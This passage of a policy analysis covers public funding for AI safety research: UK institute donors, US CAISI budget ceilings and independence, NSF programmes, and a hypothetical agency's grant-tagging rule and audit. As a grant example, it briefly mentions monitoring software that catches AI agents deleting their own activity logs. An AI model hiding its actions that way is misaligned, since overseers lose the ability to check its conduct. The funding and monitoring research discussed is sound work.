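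In its annual report, DSIT calls the institute the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. The evidence it gives is mostly outputs: models tested, agreements signed, staff hired and a report on trends. These are real achievements for an organisation less than four years old. Yet an institute could test 30 models without changing any of them, just as the EU's science-and-society programme could promote 381 institutional changes without much effect on research.

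Stronger evidence would come from companies' decisions. The minister who told the Lords about Mythos and Fable said that the institute's early access helped identify risks in advance. An evaluator would want to know which risks the institute found, whether Anthropic had already found them, and what Anthropic changed before release. Some answers would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker, but auditors with security clearance could read the files and publish a judgement on how often the institute's findings changed a company's decisions.

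### Money from the companies under test

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding, although OpenAI's own Superalignment team had been short of computing power. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, explained the gift in the UK government announcement by saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions". Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project, so the companies' combined share is larger. The institute tests some of these donors' models.

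OpenAI's funding probably poses little direct danger to the institute's testing. The money goes to outside researchers and equals only about 2 percent of the institute's £240 million. If OpenAI withdrew, the Alignment Project would lose about 12 average-sized grants, but the testing teams would keep their public funding. The funding is more likely to affect the choice of research, because donors may prefer projects that help them build better products to projects that might give a regulator grounds to delay a product.

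The same people also tend to be involved in both awarding and receiving grants. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received one of the grants. Another member of the advisory board works at Google DeepMind. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, which should limit conflicts of interest, but overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field.

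Companies have more influence over the institute through their control of access to models than through their donations. The institute needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. A company that resented a critical report could hand over its next model late, leaving the institute a few days for work that needs weeks. Public funding alone does not solve this problem, though a legal right to test models would.

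The October package brings the government and the companies closer together. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the institute's increase. Ministers may be slower to criticise companies whose help they have just announced as a "vote of confidence" in Britain. Ending the Alignment Project's dependence on OpenAI would be much cheaper, since replacing the company's entire contribution would take less than 5 percent of the £120 million that the institute is about to receive.

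## The United States' AI testing centre and science agencies

The United States has a testing centre much like Britain's but with about an eighth of the funding. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

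CAISI has a small, specified sum within much larger budgets. NIST's laboratories received $843.9 million in 2026, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invests more than $700 million a year in AI research. Congress does not specify how much of either amount should go to safety.

### A floor of $55 million and a ceiling of $10 million

In January 2026 Congress passed the spending bill that covers NIST. In a joint statement published with the bill, the appropriations committees told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding its AI work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

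The committees set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research in general, but only a maximum of $10 million for the testing centre, so NIST could give the centre nothing. The $55 million minimum doesn't guarantee the centre any money either, because NIST could meet it with other AI work, such as benchmarks for factory robots.

Even people who lobby for this money misstate which amounts are minimums and which are maximums. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) announced that the bill allotted "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI research, but $55 million was the minimum. In April, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI, though $10 million was only the maximum. Anyone who mistakes the maximum for an allocation will expect the centre to get $10 million and may not check whether it did.

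### The legal force of a committee statement

Both amounts come from the committees' statement. American courts treat the text of an appropriations act as binding, but not the guidance that committees publish with it. The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had closed a programme for disabled Native American children, which it had funded from a lump-sum appropriation. Committees had discussed the programme in their reports, but no appropriations act named it. The Supreme Court ruled that the decision was up to the agency and that courts could not review it.

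Congress can make a spending amount binding in two ways, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft of next year's bill, uses both. The bill's own text provides "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade duties against China. For economic development grants, it requires officials to follow the amounts in a table in the committee's statement, which would give that table the force of law. Congress could protect CAISI's money in either way.

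A committee statement still has practical force, because agencies need the same committees to approve their budgets every year. Federal Budget IQ reports that for 2026, agencies had to submit spending plans within 45 days and get the committees' approval before cutting any programme listed in the report or moving its money. This protection is hard to use when the report sets only a ceiling, because a centre that receives $6 million is still within "up to" $10 million.

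Agencies do not always comply with congressional funding instructions. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that Senate appropriators have objected to the administration's breach of earlier limits on cuts to parts of NSF. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes those cuts, but the objection comes from a committee with a Republican majority.

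### More for the centre and less for the laboratories

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to expand CAISI while cutting most of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that CAISI's budget would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027. Funding for the laboratory programmes as a whole would fall 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI is the only research area with an increase. Quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million.

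NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what its laboratories receive. The total rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, but the laboratories' own funding fell slightly. The 2026 total included $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress chose.

NIST requested $16 million in new money for CAISI. Of this, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The rapid testing is largely AI safety research. Promoting these values fits that description less well, because a model can express them and still help someone attack a power station. NIST also lists the worldwide adoption of American AI among the aims of the increase, so the centre's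 budget could grow faster than its safety research.

The centre's increase would leave funding for NIST's other AI work unchanged. NIST had $56 million for AI in 2026, including $10 million for the centre, and requested $73 million for 2027, including $27 million for the centre. That leaves $46 million for other AI work in each year. Funding for cybersecurity and privacy research, which the centre might draw on to test for cyber threats, would fall from $88 million to $85 million.

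NIST planned 34 new posts, most for scientists and engineers paid either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Pay and benefits would cost only about $5 million in the first year because NIST expected vacancies to leave a quarter of staff time unfilled. Much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and running costs, and only $0.8 million to grants. The British institute, by contrast, runs a large programme of grants for outside researchers.

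NIST has also been slow to commit its AI money. In 2025 it had $51 million for AI and committed $38.2 million. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's budget, presumably by using leftover money. An auditor checking the $55 million floor would therefore have to look at NIST's commitments over several years as well as the funding it received in a single year.

### Reconciling five figures for one centre

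Officials, journalists and researchers have published several budgets for CAISI, and most of the differences have a simple explanation.

| Figure ($ million) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 10 | The ceiling for 2026 |
| 11 | NIST's starting point for the 2027 request |
| 15 | The 2026 ceiling plus half of a two-year loan |
| 27 | The 2027 request in NIST's budget submission |
| 28 | The 2027 request in NIST's later presentation |

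The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, helps explain the gap between $27 million and $28 million. It splits the $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million of general adjustments, mostly for rising costs. If NIST assigned all the adjustments to CAISI, the centre's $10 million became $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the $16.053 million then gives exactly $27 million. The presentation seems to have added the full $17 million to the rounded $11 million, which counts the adjustments twice and gives $28 million.

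The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group. IFP included $5 million for 2026 from a $10 million loan that a government technology fund had spread over two years. The total is a fair measure of what the centre could spend, but the loan does not provide a lasting budget. All these figures assume that NIST gave the centre the full $10 million the ceiling allows.

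### What the centre might need

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned it. The estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring progress, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The other $32 million would cover computing power, contracts, and management and support staff. A limited version of CAISI that could run basic tests and write baseline standards would cost $26 million, close to the White House request.

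IFP based these figures on conversations with staff at evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's institute. It assumed each employee would cost about $350,000, including overheads, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. By its formula, computing power would take about $6 million of the $84 million, which could be too little if testing the newest models becomes more expensive.

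IFP's $84 million estimate adds up the costs of a list of tasks, some of which, such as promoting American standards abroad, are not safety research. IFP also campaigns for a larger centre. Its estimate is still more useful than an arbitrary percentage, because a sceptical legislator can remove a task and subtract its cost.

IFP pointed out that the White House prepared its budget request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks. Weeks after Mythos came out, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. This supports IFP's case for a stronger centre, though a bigger testing budget would not by itself have given another agency access.

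### The positions in Congress

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested. The Senate committee's bill, published in November, would give NIST as a whole $1.1 billion.

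| $ billion | 2026 budget | White House request for 2027 | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all programmes | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.1 |
| NSF | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

The House total for NIST includes about $275 million for projects chosen by members of Congress. The Senate's figures come from its Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which mentions AI as one of several fields the money supports but gives no amount for CAISI. Congress has not yet agreed on a final bill, so a stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December.

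A separate bill would write the centre into permanent law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is less than the White House had requested for 2027 alone. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million. He then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

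The committee added to the centre's duties more readily than to its funding. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members gave the centre work on interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers), AI systems that carry out AI research, and standards for AI agents. Obernolte withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

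Authorising money only gives Congress permission to provide it later. An earlier law authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, but the White House requested $4 billion. A larger House bill on AI would authorise $300 million for CAISI over three years, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and let it pay experts more than the usual government limits. The bill would also override state AI laws, so the centre's funding could depend on a dispute that has little to do with research.

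### Whether a named budget kept the centre independent

The centre kept its $10 million during 2026, but lost two directors and stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press described the year's events in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

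In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both of whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

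These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but critics and a White House official agree on the direction of the change. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Neither account gives an example of an altered finding, and the centre may be testing as many models as before. The public cannot tell, because the reports that would show it have stopped.

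The White House official justified the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This is a serious argument, because a test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody with authority reads the result. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

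There is little sign of the extra money so far. The White House made its $27 million request in April, at about the time Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move planned in October cannot explain it. The request for 2028 will be a better test. Even if it brings a large increase, the centre could become less independent, because an office that depends on the president's support to grow has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings.

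OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is less awkward than a donation, because Congress would control the funds, but a company whose models the centre tests is still lobbying to increase the centre's budget.

The budget line did help outsiders notice what was happening. In its 2027 request, NIST set a target of eight published evaluation reports that year if Congress approved the increase, and four if it did not. The fiscal year began on 1 October, so Congress can soon compare the target with what the centre has published. The number of reports does not measure their quality, but the centre would find it hard to explain publishing none.

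Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close, but the president could still dismiss its director at will, and the government could still keep its reports from the public. A ring-fenced budget would protect the centre's funding, but its troubles in 2026 were mostly about who ran it and who could read its work.

### Safety research at the National Science Foundation

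NSF, the country's main funder of university computer science, once had a named programme for AI safety. It launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with up to $20 million, some of it from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. University teams had to find ways to show that a machine-learning system would stay within stated safety limits, even in conditions its designers had not foreseen. For example, a team might try to guarantee that a delivery drone would land safely in weather missing from its training data.

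The call for proposals excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better general performance. This made it harder to relabel ordinary AI research as safety research. For example, a team could not present an image classifier as safety research merely because it made fewer mistakes. The first awards, in late 2023, totalled $10.9 million.

The programme was small and temporary. Its call covered two rounds of applications, in 2023 and 2024. Its $20 million, spread over two years, is about 1.4 percent of the more than $700 million that NSF invests in AI each year. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's current page about the field, groups the agency's work under research institutes, a shared computing resource and workforce training, with no heading for safety. Teams in those programmes may well study safety, but the page doesn't show how much they spend on it.

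NSF also reports its AI request as a single total, $655.2 million for 2027, which is less than in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's briefing. If Congress approved that cut, the total wouldn't show whether safety research had shrunk by more or less than other AI work. Safety proposals would also face much stiffer competition, because under the request NSF expects to fund 7 percent of proposals across all subjects, down from 18 percent.

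Neither appropriations committee has accepted such a deep cut to NSF, so the competition may not become that severe. The House bill would cut NSF's budget by about 20 percent, compared with the nearly 55 percent the White House proposed, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The Senate bill would keep the budget close to its current level.

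### Federal statistics and the Genesis Mission

The US government collects figures on its agencies' AI research through NITRD, a programme that coordinates computing research. The tables NITRD published up to 2024 divided AI spending by agency and separated research on AI itself from the use of AI in other computing research, but they had no category for safety. Auditors could find the misfiled nanotechnology projects only because agencies reported risk research as a separate category. For AI, auditors would first have to decide which projects count as safety research.

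A share for safety is equally hard to find in the Genesis Mission, a programme of about $5 billion to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is linking the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The House committee's briefing lists $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems and $115 million for using AI at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, but no amount for making the AI systems themselves safe. The Department of Energy has published 26 challenges in energy, basic science and national security.

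Much of the mission's security work probably uses AI to deal with dangers that AI does not cause. For example, a model that helps physicists predict how a warhead ages is useful for nuclear safety, not AI safety. Other parts are harder to classify. The department describes the platform's computing network as secure, and engineers who stop an attacker from taking over the platform's AI agents are doing AI safety work, even if it is funded under another budget heading.

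One percent of the mission's budget would be $50 million, five times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. The published figures don't show whether the mission already spends that much on AI safety or almost nothing.

### From artificial to super intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. NSF says it is updating its communications to comply. Its page now describes super intelligence research going back to the early 1960s, but the button for finding grants in the field still searches for "artificial intelligence".

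So far the change seems to affect names, not budget categories. NSF's notice mentions only communications, and the agencies published their 2027 requests, which used AI as the heading, five months before the order. The 2028 requests will be the first to show whether the categories change too.

Even a change of name can distort comparisons over time. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems much smarter than people, as OpenAI did in 2023. Before the order, a search of grant titles for that word would have found mostly work on the long-term risks of AI. If grant titles adopt the new term, the same search could also return software that counts cows in satellite photographs, and safety research might appear to grow only because the vocabulary had changed.

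## How an AI research agency could fund and track safety work

A hypothetical national agency spends $500 million a year on AI research through about 2,000 grants. Its minister wants a tenth of that, $50 million, to go to AI safety research. The agency could create a separate $50 million budget line. It could instead require its existing programmes to spend 10 percent of their combined budget on safety and tag the grants that count. Or it could create a smaller line of $30 million and require every other programme to address safety in its own field.

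| | Separate $50 million line | 10 percent target met by tagging | $30 million line plus a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses projects | A safety director | Managers of the general programmes | The safety director for the line, general managers for the rest |
| What the agency publishes | Every safety grant and its cost | One percentage and a list of tagged grants | Every grant under the line and, separately, each programme's safety work |
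| Who answers for it | The safety director | The chief executive, for the total only | The safety director for the line, each manager for the duty |
| Likeliest failure | Other programmes drop their safety work | Managers relabel existing work | The duty shrinks to a paragraph in the application form |

With a separate budget line, a legislator can summon the safety director and ask why nobody is studying a particular danger. The weakness is that the general programmes, which receive the other $450 million, may drop the safety work they already fund.

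The tagging target is the easiest to set up and to meet on paper. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, sorted NSF's AI grants by topic. Robustness received about 6 percent of the money, interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each, and privacy-preserving methods about 5 percent after a steep rise. Together these make up about 15 percent, if no grant is counted twice. An agency with similar grants and a broad definition of safety could announce a 10 percent target and exceed it immediately without funding anything new.

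Under the combined design, the general programmes would have to spend $20 million on safety, a little over 4 percent of their $470 million, to match the separate line. The Federation of American Scientists recommended a similar combination to NSF, with dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI and attention to trustworthiness in every AI application. The agency should publish the two amounts side by side and never add them together, because the $30 million is a budget and the general programmes' figure is an estimate.

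### What wrong tags would hide

Suppose the agency tags 200 grants worth $50 million as safety work and reports that it has met its 10 percent target. If it overstated the total by as much as the EU did with its climate tags, one third of that money would not count, and real spending would be $33.3 million, or 6.7 percent of the budget. If the error were about one fifth, as auditors found in American nanotechnology, real spending would be about $40 million, or 8 percent.

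This is an illustration, not a forecast. Much of the EU's error came from coefficients that this agency would not use. The American agencies had no target to meet, so they had less reason to broaden their category.

The agency would have to report 15 percent under the larger error, or 12.5 percent under the smaller one, to be sure that 10 percent really went to safety research. A changing error would do more harm than a steady one, because a steady error still lets outsiders compare one year with the next. If the error grew from a fifth to a third while the reported share stayed at 10 percent, safety research would lose almost $7 million a year.

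### A classification rule and three grants

The agency needs a rule that a programme officer can apply in a few minutes and a stranger can check later. It might read:

An agency could count a grant as AI safety research if the grant's main purpose is to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems, if the agency would not have funded it without that purpose, and if the applicants name a result that would show progress on safety even if AI systems became no more capable.

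The officer would give their reasons in one sentence, and a colleague from another programme would check them. If the two disagreed, the agency would list the grant in a published "disputed" column and not count it towards any target. When just part of a project qualified, the agency would count that part only if it had its own budget.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities, is a good source of test cases. It asked specialists to rate the topics they knew from a list of 105. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster with over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also scored its tractability, meaning that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each topic a score out of 25.

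The first example is a team that wants to build software to monitor AI agents and raise an alarm when one deletes its own activity log. This is clearly safety research, because the danger comes from the agents and the team can measure how many hidden violations its software catches. Agent monitoring came fourth in the survey, with a score of 19.7.

A second team wants to train a model that predicts river floods a day earlier than existing forecasts. The project could save many lives, but the grant does not count as AI safety work because AI does not cause the floods. Part of the grant would count if the team had a separate budget for studying how its model fails and what happens when emergency services trust a wrong forecast.

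A third team proposes to predict which new abilities will appear as AI models grow. This topic came first in the survey, with 21.25, yet one respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities could cancel out its safety benefits. A government could use a reliable forecast to learn that the next generation of models will be able to attack power grids, but a company could also use it to decide which model to train next. The officer should look at what the team promises to deliver. The proposal would satisfy the rule if the team promised to send testers forecasts of specific dangerous abilities before the models exist, but not if it promised a general formula for getting more ability out of a given amount of computing power. If it promised both without separate budgets, the officer would put it in the disputed column.

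The survey is more useful for finding topics for funding calls than for setting budget shares. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and the top-ranked topic received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Detecting hidden abilities in models ranked sixth with a score of 18.6, but 16 people rated it, so it is probably a safer choice than its rank suggests. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the answers were anonymous.

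### When a safety score mostly measures ability

The last condition in the rule addresses safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named and measured the problem. Such relabelling is easy because many safety tests also give higher scores to models that are simply more capable.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results that best separated the models, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation between them. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they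 are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
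| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so the first four benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to ability as a typical capability benchmark. A developer could have raised its ETHICS score just by training a larger model. A benchmark's name did not indicate how its scores were related to ability. In the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation was −37 percent for questions with too little information to answer and 77 percent for those with enough.

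Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of new safety benchmarks publish this correlation. The agency could require it from any applicant who proposes to measure success with a benchmark. Applicants should calculate it on current models, because the 2024 figures come from outdated systems such as Llama 3.

An agency should not reject grant applications automatically because of a high correlation. The correlation is calculated across different models, whereas a safety project often tries to improve one. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. But a team that tries two calibration methods on the same model can still use the score to find the better one.

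The harder dispute is over scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers in this field often use QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and scores on both correlate closely with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that much of the field's work amounts to repackaged capability research. That criticism is fair for a project that reports only a higher score on the questions. It seems too harsh for an experiment that uses the questions to test whether a less knowledgeable judge can tell when a model's answer is wrong. Under the rule, only the experiment would pass.

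A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is any good, either. A test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

### Auditing 60 of the 200 tagged grants

An outside auditor does not have to read all 200 tagged grants. Suppose the auditor draws 60 at random, reads the proposals and finds that 12, or 20 percent, fail the rule. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

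margin = 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

where *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the 60 grants read and *N* is all 200. The second fraction reduces the margin because the auditor has read a large part of the whole. The result is 8.5 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 11.5 and 28.5 percent, or between 23 and 57 grants.

If the auditor found 20 wrong tags instead, the rate would be 33 percent with a margin of 10 points. A sample of 60 is therefore large enough to distinguish a modest tagging problem from a very serious one, but not to show whether the error rate rose from 20 to 25 percent in a year.

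These figures are based on the number of grants, but the minister cares about dollars. If ten grants of $2 million each make up $20 million of the $50 million, a mistake on one of them matters more than a dozen mistakes on the smaller grants. The auditor should read all ten, which covers 40 percent of the money, and draw the other 50 grants in the sample at random from the remaining 190.

Safety work among the 1,800 untagged grants is much harder to estimate. If the auditor read 60 of those and found three that qualified, the best guess would be 90 missed grants, but the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 250. At the average grant size, that is between $5 million and over $60 million. The agency would need a sample of several hundred grants to estimate with any confidence how much safety research it had overlooked.

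The margin of error accounts only for chance in which grants are sampled. If the auditor misreads the rule, a larger sample won't correct the mistake. Two people should therefore read each sampled grant separately, and the audit should state how often they disagreed.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Persuading a researcher to do different work can be very expensive, whereas relabelling a grant costs nothing. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated the cost of redirecting researchers using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites applications on subjects it wants to strengthen. The study covered 453 of these calls, issued between 2006 and 2009. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money it offered, then estimated how both factors affected the scientist's decision to apply. The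 model also accounted for how much competition scientists expected.

The similarity of scientists' work to a call's subject mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to the subject was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. In an earlier version of the study, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's research by one standard deviation, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called a shift of that size a "qualitatively small difference".

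If that price held in AI, the whole $50 million would persuade only 50 established researchers to change their topics slightly. The price may well be lower in AI, because a computer scientist who changes subject does not have to replace a laboratory full of equipment or animals, and young researchers have less to give up. But an AI researcher who dislikes the agency's topics can often take a well-paid job in a company, which could push the price up.

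According to Myers, the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Still, the agency should write its calls for people who already work close to the subject. A specialist in network security could start on the security of AI agents within months, whereas an expert in image recognition might need years to contribute to alignment theory. Part of the budget line should also pay for doctoral students, who have not yet settled on a direction.

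The same finding counts against an unfunded duty. Every researcher would be asked to move a little towards safety and would get nothing in return, so most can be expected to change the wording of their application but not their research.

### Conditions that can hold up a grant

Stanford University enforces its Ethics and Society Review by withholding money from researchers in participating grant programmes until they have completed a review of their project's risks to society (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). Ordinary ethics boards mostly consider the people who take part in a study, but a project that trains a model on public data may have no participants and still produce a tool for mass surveillance.

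The reviewers asked the teams behind 16 grants to continue the discussion with them. According to The Stanford Daily, all said they would voluntarily go through the process again, and 67 percent said it had influenced the design of their research. That figure probably covers only those who answered the question, since 67 percent of 16 is not a whole number. The researchers were also reporting on their own work to the university that runs the review, and their answers do not show whether the new designs were safer. Even so, a condition that changed some designs before the work began did more than most of the European Union's duties on responsible research.

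By late 2024, Stanford's AI institute had required the review for its grants for five years, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) shared the lessons with the federal government. They included administrative difficulties, which would be much greater at a national agency. According to the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024), NSF was then still collecting advice on how to carry out a provision of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act that required it to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its review of proposals.

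The imaginary agency could take $3 million from its $30 million line and hire 12 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads. They could not properly review all 1,880 grants in the general programmes. If the agency used a short questionnaire to pick out the riskiest tenth, each specialist would have about 16 projects a year, few enough to read the proposals and talk to the teams. The agency would release no money for any of these projects until the specialists had approved its safety plan.

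With the specialists and the power to hold up a grant, the combined design would be better than a separate line, because the agency could address safety while researchers were still designing their systems. Without them, the agency would do better to put the full $50 million into a separate line. In either case, it should not count a grant as safety research just because it passed the review, since the grant may be for something else, such as forecasting floods.

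### How large the safety budget should be

So far the 10 percent is only the minister's wish. Others have proposed amounts that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For the imaginary agency, a third would be $167 million. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, so a third would be about $1.1 billion a year. The New Lines Institute (2026) asked for $1.5 billion over five years, which averages $300 million a year, or about 9 percent of the 2025 spending. But its proposal covers only safety-critical research on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logical rules.

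In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) based the estimate on the size of the risk rather than on existing budgets. The amount Americans usually pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, or 90 times the country's entire non-defence AI research budget.

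The calculation depends on how much risk the spending removes. It shows that society should be willing to pay a great deal for effective protection, but not whether another $100 billion in research grants would provide it.

RAND, an American research institute, took a different approach in a March 2026 study of a $10 billion national programme. It used break-even analysis, which asks how much harm a programme would have to prevent to cover its cost. The answer does not require anyone to know the true probability of a disaster:

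reduction in probability × damage avoided ≥ cost of the programme

A $10 billion programme would break even if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Preventing smaller accidents could also justify the expense. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost American firms more than $5 billion, according to estimates cited in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). Preventing two AI failures on that scale would pay for the programme. A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the research would prevent even one, so it is more useful to debate what particular projects can achieve.

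None of these calculations shows how much an agency can spend well next year. At Myers's price for moving established scientists, a sudden jump to $167 million would probably fund a lot of existing work relabelled as safety research. The agency could start with $50 million and publish the total cost of the safety proposals that its reviewers judged good enough but it could not fund. If that total were $25 million, there would be a strong case for a larger budget. If it were zero, more money should go first to training people.

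### Expiry dates, transfers and published reports

The agency still has to decide when the safety money expires, who may move it and what the public can see. A budget line can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

An expiry date can apply to the money or to the whole programme. Money that can be spent over three years would spare the safety director the yearly rush to spend that NIH's institutes face, but the programme itself needs to last longer. In the expert survey, specialists rated controlling access to AI systems at 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such security problems probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A review in the fifth year, with a decision a year before any closure, would let the agency end a failing programme without driving out its staff early.

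The chief executive should be able to move up to 3 percent of the safety money to fill gaps elsewhere, and should need the legislature's consent to move more. The American AIDS research office works under the same 3 percent limit. A complete ban on transfers would be too rigid, because the agency might have to return money it could not spend. The rule should also cover computing time and staff posts. Otherwise the safety programme could keep its $50 million but lose the machines and people it needs to spend it.

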